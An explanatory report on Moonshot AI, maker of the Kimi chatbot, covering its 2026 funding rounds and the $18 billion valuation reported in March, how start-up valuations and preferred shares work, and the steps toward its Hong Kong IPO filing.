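# Moonshot AI's $18 billion funding talks and Hong Kong listing plan of March 2026

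## Moonshot AI and how private companies are priced

Moonshot AI is a Beijing company that develops the Kimi chatbot and the AI models behind it. Bloomberg's *Chinese AI start-up Moonshot seeking funds at US$18 bil valuation*, published on 14 March 2026, reported that the company hoped to raise up to $1 billion at a proposed valuation of about $18 billion. A second agency report, published by China Daily on 26 March 2026 as *Moonshot is said to consider Hong Kong IPO as AI stocks flourish*, said Moonshot was in early talks with China International Capital Corporation and Goldman Sachs about an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public. Both reports cited anonymous sources, and Moonshot did not comment on either.

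Nobody had yet paid the price given in the first report. Understanding what it would have meant if somebody had requires some knowledge of the company and more of how start-ups are valued.

### The company, its rivals and their need for cash

Yang Zhilin, a computer scientist with a doctorate from Carnegie Mellon University, started Moonshot in 2023 with Zhang Yutao, Zhou Xinyu and Wu Yuxin. All four had studied at Tsinghua University in Beijing, according to The Wire China (2025). The company's Chinese name translates as "Dark Side of the Moon", after the Pink Floyd album. Yang and Zhang came from an earlier start-up, Recurrent AI, which received a stake in Moonshot. Caixin Global (2026) reported that five Recurrent AI investors nevertheless filed for arbitration in Hong Kong, alleging that the two men had begun raising money for Moonshot before they obtained the necessary waivers. Negotiations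 over equity were continuing in September 2026.

Kimi came out in October 2023. It became one of the best-known chatbots in China because it could handle long texts, at first up to 200,000 Chinese characters at once and by early 2024 up to two million. In early 2025, releases from DeepSeek, a Hangzhou developer, drew investors' attention to model quality. Moonshot then cut its advertising, dropped a model it was developing and put its resources into Kimi K2, which it released in July 2025. K2 has a trillion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts during training, and is open-weight, meaning others can download those parameters and run the model themselves. An upgrade, K2.5, was the current version when the March 2026 reports appeared. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, followed in July 2026.

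The company makes money in two main ways. The chatbot is free, but heavier users buy a subscription. *Moonshot AI*, a profile by the investment-research firm Sacra, listed international plans from $19 to $199 a month as of October 2026. Businesses and software developers pay by the token, a unit of text equal to about four Latin letters or one Chinese character. For K3, the basic price was $3 per million tokens sent to the model and $15 per million tokens it produced. Open weights complicate this business because other firms can host Kimi and sell access to it. K3's licence therefore requires companies that sell access to hosted models to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before commercial use if they and their affiliates have combined revenue of more than $20 million over any twelve consecutive months. Bloomberg reported that in March Moonshot still trailed Zhipu and MiniMax in turning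 its technology into sales.

Zhipu and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, so investors valuing Moonshot could compare it with two public companies in the same business. Zhipu, also called Z.ai and listed as Knowledge Atlas Technology, grew out of Tsinghua in 2019. Its co-founder Tang Jie ran the laboratory where Yang worked as a student. MiniMax competes with Zhipu and Moonshot, selling access to its models and agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks). The Chinese press counted all three among the "six little tigers", a group of young companies building large language models.

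All of these companies need a great deal of money. A developer pays to train a model before it earns anything, then pays for the computing power behind each answer, including answers to people who use the model for free. Sacra named training and the chips for serving requests as Moonshot's major costs, and noted that the company recommends at least 64 AI processors for running K3. A new model also doesn't stay competitive for long. According to Sacra, newer Chinese models had already overtaken K3's July test results. Caixin Global (2025) reported that Zhipu would put about 70% of its roughly HK$5 billion in IPO proceeds into model development between 2026 and 2028, or some $450 million in total. Six months after listing, Zhipu sought about $4 billion more from investors, according to a term sheet that Reuters saw and The Standard reported.

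### How a funding round sets a price

Shares in a private company do not trade on an exchange, so its valuation is based on a price that the company negotiates with a small number of investors for a batch of new shares. Multiplying that price by the total number of shares, old and new, gives the *post-money valuation*, which includes the cash the investors put in. Subtracting that cash gives the *pre-money valuation*.

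The March figure could have been either. Suppose, for illustration, that Moonshot had 1.7 billion shares before the deal and raised the full $1 billion.

- If $18 billion was post-money, the existing company was worth $17 billion, or $10 a share. The new investors would get 100 million shares out of 1.8 billion, a stake of 5.6%.
- If $18 billion was pre-money, each existing share was worth $10.59. The investors would get about 94 million shares, or 5.3% of a company now valued at $19 billion.

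Bloomberg's March report did not specify whether the $18 billion valuation was before or after the new investment. In June, Bloomberg's *China’s Moonshot AI Seeks $30 Billion Value in New Funding Talks* (2026) gave the value in the round then closing as $20 billion "after the investment". For the March talks, the two readings differ by about $1 billion, which is probably no larger than the imprecision in "about $18 billion".

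The difference between pre-money and post-money valuations matters more when investors buy a large part of a company, as Alibaba did. Alibaba's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report* (2024) records a total investment of about $0.8 billion in Moonshot for a stake of about 36%, which implies a value of about $2.2 billion for the whole company. Sacra reports that Alibaba led a $1 billion financing in February 2024 at a valuation of $2.5 billion. At that valuation, $0.8 billion would have bought 32% of Moonshot if the figure was post-money and 23% if it was pre-money. The post-money reading fits better, but rounding does not explain the remaining gap. Alibaba reported only its total investment for the year, so it may have bought some of its shares at a lower price.

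Alibaba's purchase was also an unusually broad test of Moonshot's value. The March talks, by contrast, covered only about a twentieth of the company, and the price of that stake would have set the stated value of the whole. Moonshot would have had the same $18 billion post-money valuation if it had raised only $500 million, for a 2.8% stake. An investor who thought the company was worth $8 billion would have stayed out, and the price would not have reflected that opinion. The buyers may also already be shareholders. Bloomberg reported that Alibaba, Tencent and the venture firm 5Y Capital had all put in more money at the previous valuation of $10 billion. When existing shareholders pay a higher price for a few new shares, they also raise the apparent value of the shares they already hold. The price is still what some well-informed parties would pay for a small stake, on terms that outsiders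 usually cannot see.

### Preferred shares and the headline figure

Those terms are the main reason a post-money valuation can overstate a company's worth. Founders and employees generally hold common shares. Investors in start-ups usually hold *preferred shares*, which give them extra rights if the company does badly and let them convert to common shares if it does well. Alibaba's annual report describes its Moonshot stake as preferred stock.

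The basic right is a liquidation preference, which lets the investor take its money back ahead of the common shareholders in a sale of the company, instead of taking its percentage. In the example at $10 a share, if a buyer later acquired Moonshot for $9 billion, half the headline value, the new investors' 5.6% would bring in $500 million as common shares, but with a preference they would take back their full $1 billion. If everybody else held common stock, the remaining $8 billion would be split among 1.7 billion shares, about $4.71 each, compared with $10 for each of the new investors' shares. The new shares were worth more than the others from the start because investors would get more for them in a bad outcome, yet the post-money formula prices every share as if it had the same protection.

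In *Squaring Venture Capital Valuations with Reality*, the finance economists Gornall and Strebulaev (2017) set out to measure the resulting gap for American "unicorns", private companies backed by venture capital with reported valuations above $1 billion. They had usable documents for 135 of the 156 companies that met their criteria. Lawyers and law students read the companies' certificates of incorporation, the legal filings that define the rights of each class of share, and coded what each class would receive in a sale, a failure or an IPO.

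Gornall and Strebulaev assumed that the newest investors had paid a fair price for their shares, including the protections attached to them. They modelled the company's future value as a random path, with high volatility and an average of four years until a sale, listing or failure, and calculated what each class of shares would then receive. They took the company's fair value to be the starting value at which the newest shares were worth what their buyers had paid. In their 2017 paper, they calculated a fair value of $771 million for a hypothetical company that had raised one earlier round and was selling $100 million of standard preferred shares at a post-money valuation of $1 billion.

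Real contracts often gave investors more generous terms. Square, the American payments company, sold shares at $15.46 in October 2014, for a post-money valuation of $6 billion, and promised the buyers at least $18.56 a share in an IPO. When Square listed thirteen months later at $9, those investors received extra shares worth $93 million under that guarantee, diluting the other shareholders. The model's estimate of Square's fair value at the 2014 round was $2.2 billion.

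In the final version of their paper, published in the *Journal of Financial Economics* in 2020, Gornall and Strebulaev found that the reported valuations of 135 companies averaged 48% above fair value. Common shares were overvalued by 56%. Once the model accounted for the contracts, 65 of the companies were worth less than $1 billion. Fourteen had reported valuations more than double their fair value. In the 2017 draft, Uber's valuation was only 12% above fair value because its latest investors had few special rights.

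Applying the average to $18 billion would give about $12 billion, which illustrates the size of the gap but is not an estimate for Moonshot. The study left out foreign companies because the researchers could not get their contracts, and Bloomberg's report gave no terms for the shares on offer in March. In the model, selling a smaller stake widens the gap because few of the shares then carry the newest protections, but a large amount of earlier preferred stock, which Moonshot had, narrows it. The results also depend on how far investors could use their rights. In the 2017 draft, the median excess fell from 37% to 27% if preferred shareholders were assumed never to hold up an IPO that would cost them money.

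The study takes the newest investors' price as fair, so it measures only the distortion from contract terms. If enthusiasm for AI led investors to overpay for ordinary shares, the model would not show it.

A rising series of valuations can mislead for the same reason as a single one. In 2008 SpaceX reported a valuation 36% higher than in its previous round, but it had promised the new investors twice their money back in a sale, and its fair value fell by 67% according to the 2017 model. More recently, some AI companies have sold shares at two prices almost at once. *The Art of the Two-Step*, from the law firm Foley & Lardner, describes rounds in which a lead investor buys at one valuation and a second batch closes at a much higher one, often within weeks. Bloomberg called Moonshot's March raise an "expanded" round, following more than $700 million raised at a $10 billion valuation, but its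 report doesn't suggest that investors had agreed to the two prices together.

### Prices set by daily trading

A listed company's *market capitalisation* is its share price multiplied by its number of shares. A post-money valuation is calculated the same way, and Gornall and Strebulaev accept this method for public companies with a single class of share, where every share is worth the same. A listed company's share price is also a better input, because many buyers and sellers set it, including people who think the price is too high and want to sell, and they can read the company's published accounts.

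Investors also reprice listed companies every trading day. When Zhipu listed on 8 January 2026, China Daily (2026) gave its market capitalisation as HK$57.89 billion, a little over $7 billion. By the time of the report on Moonshot's listing talks, Zhipu and MiniMax were each worth roughly $40 billion. MiniMax was down to about $20 billion in June, according to The Next Web (2026), and in July, Fortune (2026) reported that Zhipu's shares fell by almost 30% in one day after Moonshot released K3. A private company's valuation stays at the level set in its last funding round until it raises money again, whatever has happened in between.

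Market capitalisation is also an imperfect measure, because only some of a company's shares trade on any day, and a larger sale may not fetch the same price. In its $4 billion share sale that July, Zhipu had to offer the new shares at 7% to 13% below the previous close. Comparing Moonshot's $18 billion with a listed rival's $40 billion therefore means comparing a negotiated price for protected shares with a trading price for ordinary ones, and neither figure is what someone could have bought the whole company for.

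An IPO usually removes the difference between the two kinds of price, because preferred shares normally convert into common ones when a company lists. The Information's *Moonshot AI Files Confidentially for Hong Kong IPO* relayed a Chinese press report of an application in September 2026, and Sacra says the listing is planned for the first quarter of 2027. Until the shares trade, Moonshot's funding rounds are the main evidence of what investors will pay for it.

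## Reports of the funding talks, checked against the rounds that closed

### What Bloomberg reported on 14 March

Bloomberg reported that Moonshot had begun talks on raising up to $1 billion at a valuation of about $18 billion, citing people who withheld their names because the discussions were private. The same people said Moonshot had secured a $500 million tranche (one instalment of a larger fundraising) at $4.3 billion towards the end of 2025, and more than $700 million at $10 billion earlier in 2026. Bloomberg wrote that the new deal would more than quadruple the company's valuation in three months, since $18 billion is about 4.2 times $4.3 billion.

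Investors had already bought at two of these three prices, but not yet at $18 billion. Bloomberg wrote that it was unclear who was taking part. Alibaba, Tencent and 5Y Capital had bought at $10 billion, but that did not commit them to paying 80% more a few weeks later. Bloomberg did not report a deadline, the share terms, any sum investors had promised, or whether the $18 billion included the new cash.

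It is also unclear whether Moonshot was starting a new round or adding to one already under way. Bloomberg wrote of "an expanded funding round", which suggests an addition, but also of discussions for "the latest round", which suggests a new one. Later accounts count Moonshot's rounds differently, perhaps for this reason.

Moonshot's silence about the report is weak evidence for or against it, because the company also did not answer Bloomberg in February, May and July, and the fundraising went ahead each time.

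### The rounds before and after the report

Moonshot's first round is the least well documented. 动察Beating's *Kimi启动IPO，赶在市场不再按梦想定价之前* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese news portal Ifeng, says the company raised more than $200 million at a post-money valuation of $300 million two months after its founding in April 2023. At that valuation, the investors would have owned about two thirds of the company. Founders rarely sell that much in a first round, so at least one of the numbers is probably wrong.

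The 2024 reports match the closed rounds more closely. Osawa and Liu reported in The Information that year that Alibaba and others had invested $1 billion at a pre-money valuation of about $1.5 billion. Adding the investment gives $2.5 billion, and The Next Web's *Moonshot AI’s $20bn valuation seals one of China’s fastest AI funding trajectories* (2026) gives the same figure as the post-money valuation. This supports treating the valuation at which Alibaba invested as post-money. Osawa and Liu also reported that Moonshot was talking to investors, including Tencent, about a pre-money valuation of $3 billion. Sacra lists the round that followed as $300 million at about $3.3 billion, which matches the reported $3 billion plus the new investment.

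Moonshot's founder, Yang, confirmed the $500 million round in a letter to staff on 31 December 2025, according to *超额融资35亿美元，月之暗面逼近500亿估值*, an article on Tencent's finance site, 腾讯财经. The article gives the $4.3 billion as a post-money valuation. IDG Capital led the round with $150 million, TechNode (2025) reported. Yang also told staff that Moonshot held more than 10 billion yuan (about $1.4 billion) in cash, so the company was not about to run out of money when it sought more in early 2026.

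Zhipu and MiniMax listed in the second week of January, and the price of Moonshot's shares began to move within days. On 19 January CNBC reported a new Moonshot round at a $4.8 billion valuation. Investors had reassessed Moonshot after seeing how the two rivals' shares performed, according to Wallstreetcn's *Kimi's valuation jumped by $500 million in a month* (2026), which relayed the CNBC story. Bloomberg's later accounts of Moonshot's fundraising omit that figure, and it is unclear whether anyone invested at that valuation.

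By mid-February Moonshot was seeking a valuation of $10 billion. Bloomberg's *China AI startup Moonshot targets US$10 bil valuation*, published on 17 February, reported that existing backers had committed more than $700 million to a "first tranche", but its sources warned that Moonshot might not reach that valuation. On the same day, however, the Chinese newspaper STAR Market Daily described the $700 million round as nearly complete at a valuation above $10 billion and said another round, at $10 billion to $12 billion, had already begun, according to CnTechPost's *Moonshot nears completion of new funding round, valuation surpasses $10 billion*. Alibaba, Tencent and 5Y Capital co-led the $700 million round. CnTechPost's *Kimi maker Moonshot valuation set to quadruple to $18 billion* adds a fourth co-leader, the medical-device maker Andon Health. Four weeks after its February report, Bloomberg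 treated $10 billion as a price that investors had paid.

The next round reported after March was larger than the one Bloomberg had described. On 6 May the Chinese business outlet LatePost reported that Moonshot was about to complete a $2 billion round at a valuation of more than $20 billion, according to CnTechPost's *Kimi maker Moonshot to raise $2 billion at $20 billion valuation*. A day later, Bloomberg's *Kimi chatbot maker Moonshot AI valued at US$20 bil in Meituan-led round* cited a statement from HF Capital, a financial adviser to some of the investors. Long-Z Investments (called Dragon Ball by some outlets), the venture arm of the food-delivery company Meituan, confirmed that it had taken part. This is the best-supported valuation of 2026 because both an adviser and an investor commented on the record.

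Meituan's fund headed the list of buyers in the "Meituan-led" round but put in only a little over $200 million. That was about a tenth of the round and bought about 1% of the company.

Even this round took longer to finish than the May headlines implied. On 8 June Bloomberg wrote that it was still "on the verge of closing". *Kimi估值升至315亿美元，ARR突破3亿美元，收入曲线现Anthropic早期特征*, a news item from the Chinese technology site TMTPost (钛媒体), reported on 30 June that the deal had recently settled, meaning that shares and money had changed hands. Jiang's *Moonshot AI eyes US$30 billion valuation as China’s AI race intensifies* reports that HF Capital had meanwhile deleted the WeChat post disclosing the terms.

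In June, before that settlement, Moonshot sought another $1 billion to $2 billion at a valuation of $30 billion. TechNode's *Kimi reaches $30 billion valuation after sixfold increase in half a year* (2026) specified that this was a pre-money figure. By the end of the month, 钛媒体 reported a valuation of $31.5 billion. The round raised $3.5 billion and closed in late July at a valuation of $35 billion, according to a Bloomberg story republished as *China’s Moonshot AI passes funding goal to hit $45.2 billion valuation* (2026), whose headline gives the valuation in Singapore dollars.

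Other reports gave different valuations for the same deal. On 22 July Jiang (2026), in *China’s Moonshot AI accelerates fundraising push ahead of planned IPO*, still put the valuation at $30 billion, while Dina (2026), in *Moonshot chases $50bn valuation with a double raise*, relayed Bloomberg's figure of $31.5 billion. Bloomberg's figure is consistent with the $35 billion valuation, since $31.5 billion before the investment plus $3.5 billion in cash is $35 billion after it. KrASIA's *Moonshot AI targets USD 50 billion valuation ahead of Hong Kong IPO* gives both figures and reports that the National AI Industry Investment Fund, a state-backed investor, was said to be among the lead investors.

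Moonshot may have confirmed the July round itself, but two versions of an article by the Shanghai news site The Paper differ on this. According to the copy on the financial portal Eastmoney, 东方财富网's *月之暗面完成超35亿美元F轮融资* (2026), the reporter confirmed the round with Moonshot. The other version, 澎湃新闻's *月之暗面完成超35亿美元F轮融资*, says only that the reporter "learned" of it.

The last private round opened immediately, at $50 billion pre-money. On 6 October, 凤凰网 (Ifeng), relaying Bloomberg, reported in *月之暗面完成IPO前融资 估值500亿美元 拟明年第一季度香港上市* (2026) that the round was complete at a valuation of about $50 billion, but did not give the amount raised or name a lead investor. Kitson (2026) gave the same valuation a day later in *Moonshot AI reaches valuation of $50 billion and targets IPO*.

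| Date | Amount | Valuation | Lead investor | Sought or closed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2023 | Over $200 million | $300 million post-money | Not named | Closed; figures doubtful | 动察Beating |
| February 2024 | About $1 billion | $1.5 billion pre-money, $2.5 billion post-money | Alibaba | Closed | Osawa and Liu; The Next Web |
| Mid-2024 | $300 million | About $3.3 billion | Not named | Closed | Sacra |
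| December 2025 | $500 million | $4.3 billion post-money | IDG Capital | Closed | TechNode; 腾讯财经 |
| January 2026 | Not given | $4.8 billion | Not named | Under way; closing unclear | Wallstreetcn |
| January–February 2026 | Over $700 million | $10 billion | Alibaba, Tencent and 5Y Capital | Closed by mid-March | Bloomberg; CnTechPost |
| February 2026 | Not given | $10–12 billion | Not named | Sought; closing unclear | CnTechPost |
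| March 2026 | Up to $1 billion | About $18 billion | Not named | Sought | Bloomberg |
| May 2026 | About $2 billion | $20 billion post-money | Meituan's Long-Z | Closed; settled in June | Bloomberg; 钛媒体 |
| June 2026 | $1–2 billion | $30 billion pre-money | Not named | Sought | Bloomberg; TechNode |
| July 2026 | $3.5 billion | $31.5 billion pre-money, $35 billion post-money | National AI Industry Investment Fund, among others | Closed | KrASIA |
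| July 2026 | Not given | $50 billion pre-money | Not named | Sought | KrASIA |
| October 2026 | Not given | About $50 billion | Not named | Closed | 凤凰网 |

### Whether a round closed at $18 billion

The sources disagree about what happened between the $10 billion and $20 billion valuations. LatePost, according to CnTechPost's summary, reported that Moonshot closed three rounds totalling $1.9 billion in January and February. 动察Beating reported that three consecutive rounds in those two months raised the valuation from $10 billion to $18 billion. If that is right, investors had already bought in at $18 billion before Bloomberg reported that the valuation was under discussion.

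Bloomberg's own reporting, however, suggests that Moonshot did not close a separate round at $18 billion. On 14 March the talks had only begun. On 26 March, when Bloomberg reported on the possible listing, Moonshot was still trying to complete a raise of up to $1 billion at a valuation of about $18 billion, according to Wallstreetcn's *Moonshot AI Reportedly Considering Hong Kong Listing with Valuation at $18 Billion* (2026). In May Bloomberg wrote that Moonshot had raised $500 million at $4.3 billion and another $700 million at $10 billion, and had then "sought" a further $1 billion. In June it called the $30 billion talks the company's "third financing in six months", a count that excludes a separate round at $18 billion.

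LatePost's figure of $1.9 billion can still be correct. Its total for the half-year to early May was a little over $3.9 billion, which is the $1.9 billion plus the new $2 billion. That half-year began in November, so the total should include December's $500 million round, which was probably one of the three, perhaps because the money arrived in January. Subtracting the $500 million and the $700 million from the $1.9 billion leaves about $700 million. That money could have come from a second tranche, which Bloomberg's phrase "first tranche" implies, or from the further round that STAR Market Daily had reported at a valuation of $10 billion to $12 billion. Neither explanation requires anyone to have invested at an $18 billion valuation in February.

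The $18 billion valuation that Moonshot sought in March was probably its valuation before the May round's investment. The round valued the company at $20 billion after an investment of about $2 billion, which implies roughly $18 billion beforehand. *月之暗面Kimi启动Pre-IPO融资，估值达500亿美元* (2026), a 5 August report on Ifeng (凤凰网) drawing on STAR Market Daily, put the rise from $18 billion to $50 billion at about three months. That timing also fits, since it would date the $18 billion valuation to early May, when news of the Meituan-led round came out.

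No source states outright that the March talks led to the May round, and the arithmetic alone cannot prove it. Moonshot could have closed a round at $18 billion post-money in February and then sold more shares in May at the same price. That would be odd, though, because the company was raising its price every few weeks and, according to LatePost, its ARR (recent income scaled up to a year) doubled between early March and April.

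The series letters are weaker evidence. December's round was Series C and The Paper calls July's Series F, which leaves D and E for the rounds in between. That would fit one round at $10 billion and one at $20 billion. But 腾讯财经 calls the May round Series D, so the sources did not all use the same letters.

No account of a separate $18 billion round gives an investor, an amount raised or a closing date. Most likely there was no such round, and Moonshot raised money in May at the valuation reported in March, from a group led by Meituan's fund and for about twice the amount first discussed. If so, the $18 billion was a pre-money valuation.

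### How far to trust a leaked target price

Bloomberg's sources were anonymous, so their motives can only be inferred. The people who know a company's asking price are mainly its managers, advisers, existing shareholders and the investors it is approaching. Most of them benefit if a high number becomes public. It gives the company a starting point for bargaining, makes hesitant investors worry about missing the deal, and raises the apparent value of existing stakes. It may also help Moonshot keep staff. LatePost reported that competitors were trying to poach its core employees and that it planned to grant more stock options, which are more attractive when the valuation is rising.

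Investors who thought $18 billion was too high a price had less reason to talk to reporters. Some might have done so to push the price down, but no such investor appears in the coverage of Moonshot's rounds.

Some of the leaks read like sales talk. In August, a 凤凰网 source who had long followed Moonshot's deals said that places in the $50 billion round had suddenly become scarce after the release of the Kimi K3 model. A week earlier, an institutional investor had told The Paper that investors were subscribing very actively and the round might close the following week. It was still open on 3 September, according to 动察Beating, and news of its completion came in October. The revenue figure in the June coverage also came from fundraising. 钛媒体 reported that Moonshot had disclosed it to investors while raising money, and that someone at an institution close to the company had passed it on.

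There are also fewer sources than the number of articles suggests, because much of the English and Chinese coverage goes back to Bloomberg, LatePost or STAR Market Daily. A person close to Kimi told 腾讯财经 that the July figures matched what that person had heard, but the person and the site may have heard the same rumour. Tencent, which owns the site, is also a Moonshot shareholder.

For all that, the leaked prices have held up. Five of them have a known outcome:

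- In 2024 Moonshot sought $3 billion before new money and apparently got it.
- It reached the $10 billion it was targeting in February 2026.
- It reached the $18 billion of March if the May round was the result of those talks. If that figure was post-money, Moonshot ended up slightly above it.
- It passed the $30 billion of June by $1.5 billion.
- It closed its last round at about the $50 billion it had sought in July.

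No closed round clearly matches the two remaining valuation targets, $4.8 billion and $10 billion to $12 billion, but Moonshot soon sold shares at or above both valuations.

The leaks were less accurate about amounts, and in the recent rounds their figures were too low. In March they reported up to $1 billion, and the May round raised about $2 billion, if it was the same deal. In June they reported $1 billion to $2 billion, and the round raised $3.5 billion in July. Demand did grow, and K3 came out while that round was still open. A company can also set a modest target so that it can later announce it raised more. The Paper wrote that the July round exceeded its target more than three times over, which is correct if the target was $1 billion. If the target was $2 billion, the top of Bloomberg's range, Moonshot raised 1.75 times what it wanted.

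The record of five out of five is weaker evidence than it sounds, because all the cases concern one company and four of them fall within eight months in which investors were eager for Chinese AI shares. A slump in the sector could have caused Moonshot to miss several of the targets, so the cases are not fully separate tests. Reporters may also be slower to hear about a price that a company quietly dropped. For most of the rounds, the evidence of the outcome is no better than the evidence of the target. Both the $50 billion target in July and the $50 billion valuation in October came from unnamed people. The record gives some reason to take an asking price reported by Bloomberg seriously as a guide to what Moonshot would get next, but it doesn't show how often such reports are right about other companies or whether the price was sensible.

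None of the reports on Moonshot's rounds describes the rights attached to the new shares, such as a liquidation preference, although those rights can account for a large part of a headline valuation. Conditions were reported only once, for the $50 billion round, when 凤凰网 wrote that investors had to pay by 15 August and that only institutions managing at least $500 million could appear directly on the shareholder register. Smaller investors would presumably have had to invest through an intermediary, and any fee would have added to their cost.

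It is also hard to tell how much cash Moonshot has received. In February its backers had "committed" $700 million, but not necessarily paid it. The news that its $2 billion deal had settled came nearly eight weeks after the news in May that it had raised the money. For the last round there is only an estimate of nearly $6 billion, which 凤凰网 published in August. It assumed that Moonshot sold about 10% of the company, as is customary, because its source had not disclosed an amount. At a pre-money valuation of $50 billion, selling 10% would make Moonshot worth about $55.6 billion afterwards on paper, while selling 2% would make it worth about $51 billion and bring in only about $1 billion.

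## Reports of the listing talks, checked against the later filing

### What Bloomberg reported on 26 March

Bloomberg's report on Moonshot's talks with China International Capital Corporation (CICC) and Goldman Sachs appeared twelve days after its story about the $18 billion valuation. Its sources said that the timing of a listing was uncertain and that the deliberations might not lead to an IPO. The story did not include a fundraising target. In the version China Daily published, Moonshot and Goldman Sachs declined to comment and CICC did not respond.

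The report of the listing talks was less likely to be proved wrong than the one about funding, because it would have been consistent with almost any later event, including Moonshot dropping the idea after speaking to the two banks. Only the choice of Hong Kong and the names of the banks were specific enough to check, and both matched the later application. Moonshot reportedly applied in Hong Kong in September, with CICC and Goldman Sachs among its sponsors, the banks that take formal responsibility for a listing application.

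### The case for waiting and the case for listing

Yang told staff in a letter of 31 December 2025, twelve weeks before the March report, that Moonshot was "in no rush for an IPO in the short term", which did not rule out a later listing. South China Morning Post's *China’s Moonshot AI raises US$500 million in latest funding round* (2026) took the quotation from LatePost's account of the letter, on which the company declined to comment.

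The argument for waiting was mainly about cash. Investors had wanted considerably more of the December round than Moonshot was selling, according to Caixin's *Moonshot AI Rules Out Quick IPO After Raising $500 Million* (2026), and the company held more than $1.4 billion in cash. TechNode reported that the new money would pay for more AI processors and faster training of the K3 model. MiniMax and Zhipu were then planning IPOs of about $540 million and $560 million. Moonshot had just raised nearly as much as either company planned to, without publishing a prospectus, and it held more cash than the two IPOs were expected to raise combined.

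The company was also growing quickly, which is a reason to sell shares later. According to Yang's letter, overseas revenue from selling access to its models grew fourfold between September and November. Raising $3 billion at December's valuation of $4.3 billion would have given new investors about 41% of the company, compared with 5.7% at a valuation of $50 billion before the investment. Nobody was offering $3 billion in December, but the comparison shows how much Moonshot gained by waiting.

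The case for listing also begins with Moonshot's need for cash. 晚点LatePost's *月之暗面向港交所秘密交表，正式启动 IPO* argued that commercial success increases a model developer's need for money, because a stronger model attracts more use and so requires more computing power. After K3 came out, Moonshot had to suspend new subscriptions temporarily so that existing customers could keep using it. Warren Yang made a similar case in *Moonshot aims for meteoric valuation with a $3 billion Hong Kong IPO plan*, written for the Hong Kong-focused site Bamboo Works, citing the city's "deep capital pool" and Moonshot's costly operations.

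Other arguments concerned timing. KrASIA's *Moonshot AI targets August 27 closing for pre-IPO round*, adapted from the Chinese site IPO Zaozhidao, suggested that K3 had given Moonshot a better pitch to investors, and that Hong Kong's appetite for AI shares was limited. Companies that list late may therefore get lower prices. DeepSeek was also planning an IPO in 2027, and the video-generation company Kling AI had chosen CICC, Goldman Sachs and UBS for an offering of at least $1 billion, according to 赵, in *中国AI双雄冲刺港股*.

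KrASIA also cited the end of a lock-up on Zhipu's shares in January 2027, after which holders could sell and might depress the share prices of similar companies. That is a good reason to list before January, but some of Moonshot's institutional investors considered the first quarter of 2027 relatively favourable. They may have expected only modest selling, or thought Moonshot could not be ready sooner.

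Yang's position in December is compatible with the talks in March, since "the short term" has no fixed length and talking to banks commits a company to little. Circumstances had also changed, as shares in Zhipu and MiniMax had soared since January. The final decision seems to have come later. Bloomberg's sources said Moonshot decided the time was right once its ARR reached $300 million in June, and was already preparing to go ahead before K3's release, according to *China's Moonshot plans IPO in 6 months after AI breakthrough* (2026). The breakthrough in the headline probably improved the terms Moonshot could hope for, but it was not the original reason for listing.

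### How a company lists in Hong Kong

A listing begins with the choice of banks. Sponsors investigate the company, help prepare its prospectus and answer to the regulators if they do that work badly. The exchange requires a company to appoint a sponsor at least two months before it applies, so if Moonshot filed at the start of September, it must have had one by early July. Overall coordinators run the share sale, collecting orders and advising on the price and on who receives shares. The same bank can be both a sponsor and an overall coordinator.

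The company then submits an application, mainly on Form A1, with a nearly complete draft of the prospectus. The exchange normally puts the draft online straight away, so anyone can read the company's accounts months before the shares trade. Since May 2025, though, specialist technology and biotech companies have been able to file confidentially. MiniMax listed under Chapter 18C, the exchange's rules for specialist technology companies, according to *MiniMax Group HK$4.8 billion IPO* by Davis Polk, its lawyers. Moonshot would presumably qualify too. An application lapses after six months unless the company renews it, which for Moonshot would be in early March 2027.

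A mainland business must also register the offering with the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC), because mainland rules treat Hong Kong as an overseas market. It must submit its papers within three working days of applying to the exchange, and answering the regulator's questions can take months. The CSRC issues a notice once it is satisfied. Its notice for Momenta, a developer of self-driving technology, allowed the company to issue up to 43,754,060 shares and required a report within 15 business days of listing, according to Internet Info Agency (2026). A notice does not guarantee that the listing will take place. Momenta was cleared for an American listing in June 2024 but then switched to Hong Kong.

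The CSRC regularly publishes a list of the companies whose filings it has accepted. gmt8press' *Ingenic Semiconductor (300223.SZ), XREAL and others are planning to list* covered the 12 June 2026 list. A company that files confidentially can ask the regulator to delay adding it to the list, so Moonshot could have applied without appearing there.

Once the company has the CSRC's notice, it goes before the exchange's Listing Committee, which can approve the application, ask for more information or refuse. After a successful hearing, a confidential applicant must publish its near-final prospectus, and the public may have only a few weeks to study it. Caixin dated the filings of Zhipu and MiniMax to mid-December 2025, and they began trading on 8 and 9 January. The whole process takes longer than three weeks, so the companies most likely applied confidentially earlier and their papers became public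 in mid-December.

The banks will already have sounded out large investors in early meetings. After the hearing, they hold a roadshow, take orders and sign up cornerstone investors, who agree to a lock-up in return for a promise of shares in advance. Cornerstone investors can take most of an offering. In Zhipu's IPO, 11 of them contributed more than HK$2.98 billion of the approximately HK$4.35 billion raised, or over two thirds, according to Linklaters (2026), a law firm that worked on the IPO.

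The size of the offering can change until pricing, which is the last step. MiniMax had planned to raise HK$4.19 billion and raised about HK$4.8 billion. That excludes the over-allotment option, which usually lets the banks sell up to 15% more shares if demand is strong. For Zhipu, an extra 15% would bring the proceeds to HK$5 billion, which probably explains why some accounts give that figure.

### From the shareholder resolution to the filing

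Less than eight weeks after the March report, Moonshot had moved from considering a listing to preparing for one. In May it emailed shareholders that it would begin dismantling its offshore structure to clear the way for a Hong Kong IPO, according to Bloomberg Law's *Moonshot AI to Overhaul Structure to Win Nod for Hong Kong IPO* (2026).

In July, Moonshot asked its investors to approve the listing. Bloomberg reported that the company had formally distributed a shareholder resolution and could list within as little as six months. *月之暗面或最快6个月内完成港股上市* (李, 2026) reported the same news, citing a source of the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily. The resolution is therefore one of the better-supported steps, although both sources could have been investors who had received the same document.

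LatePost reported on Wednesday 2 September that Moonshot had confidentially submitted its A1 form that week. The next day, Reuters' *Chinese AI firm Moonshot files confidentially for Hong Kong IPO* cited three people with knowledge of the plans, one of whom said the company aimed to raise $3 billion. Reuters named Goldman Sachs, CICC and Deutsche Bank as the banks working on the offering. Goldman Sachs and Deutsche Bank declined to comment, and CICC did not immediately respond.

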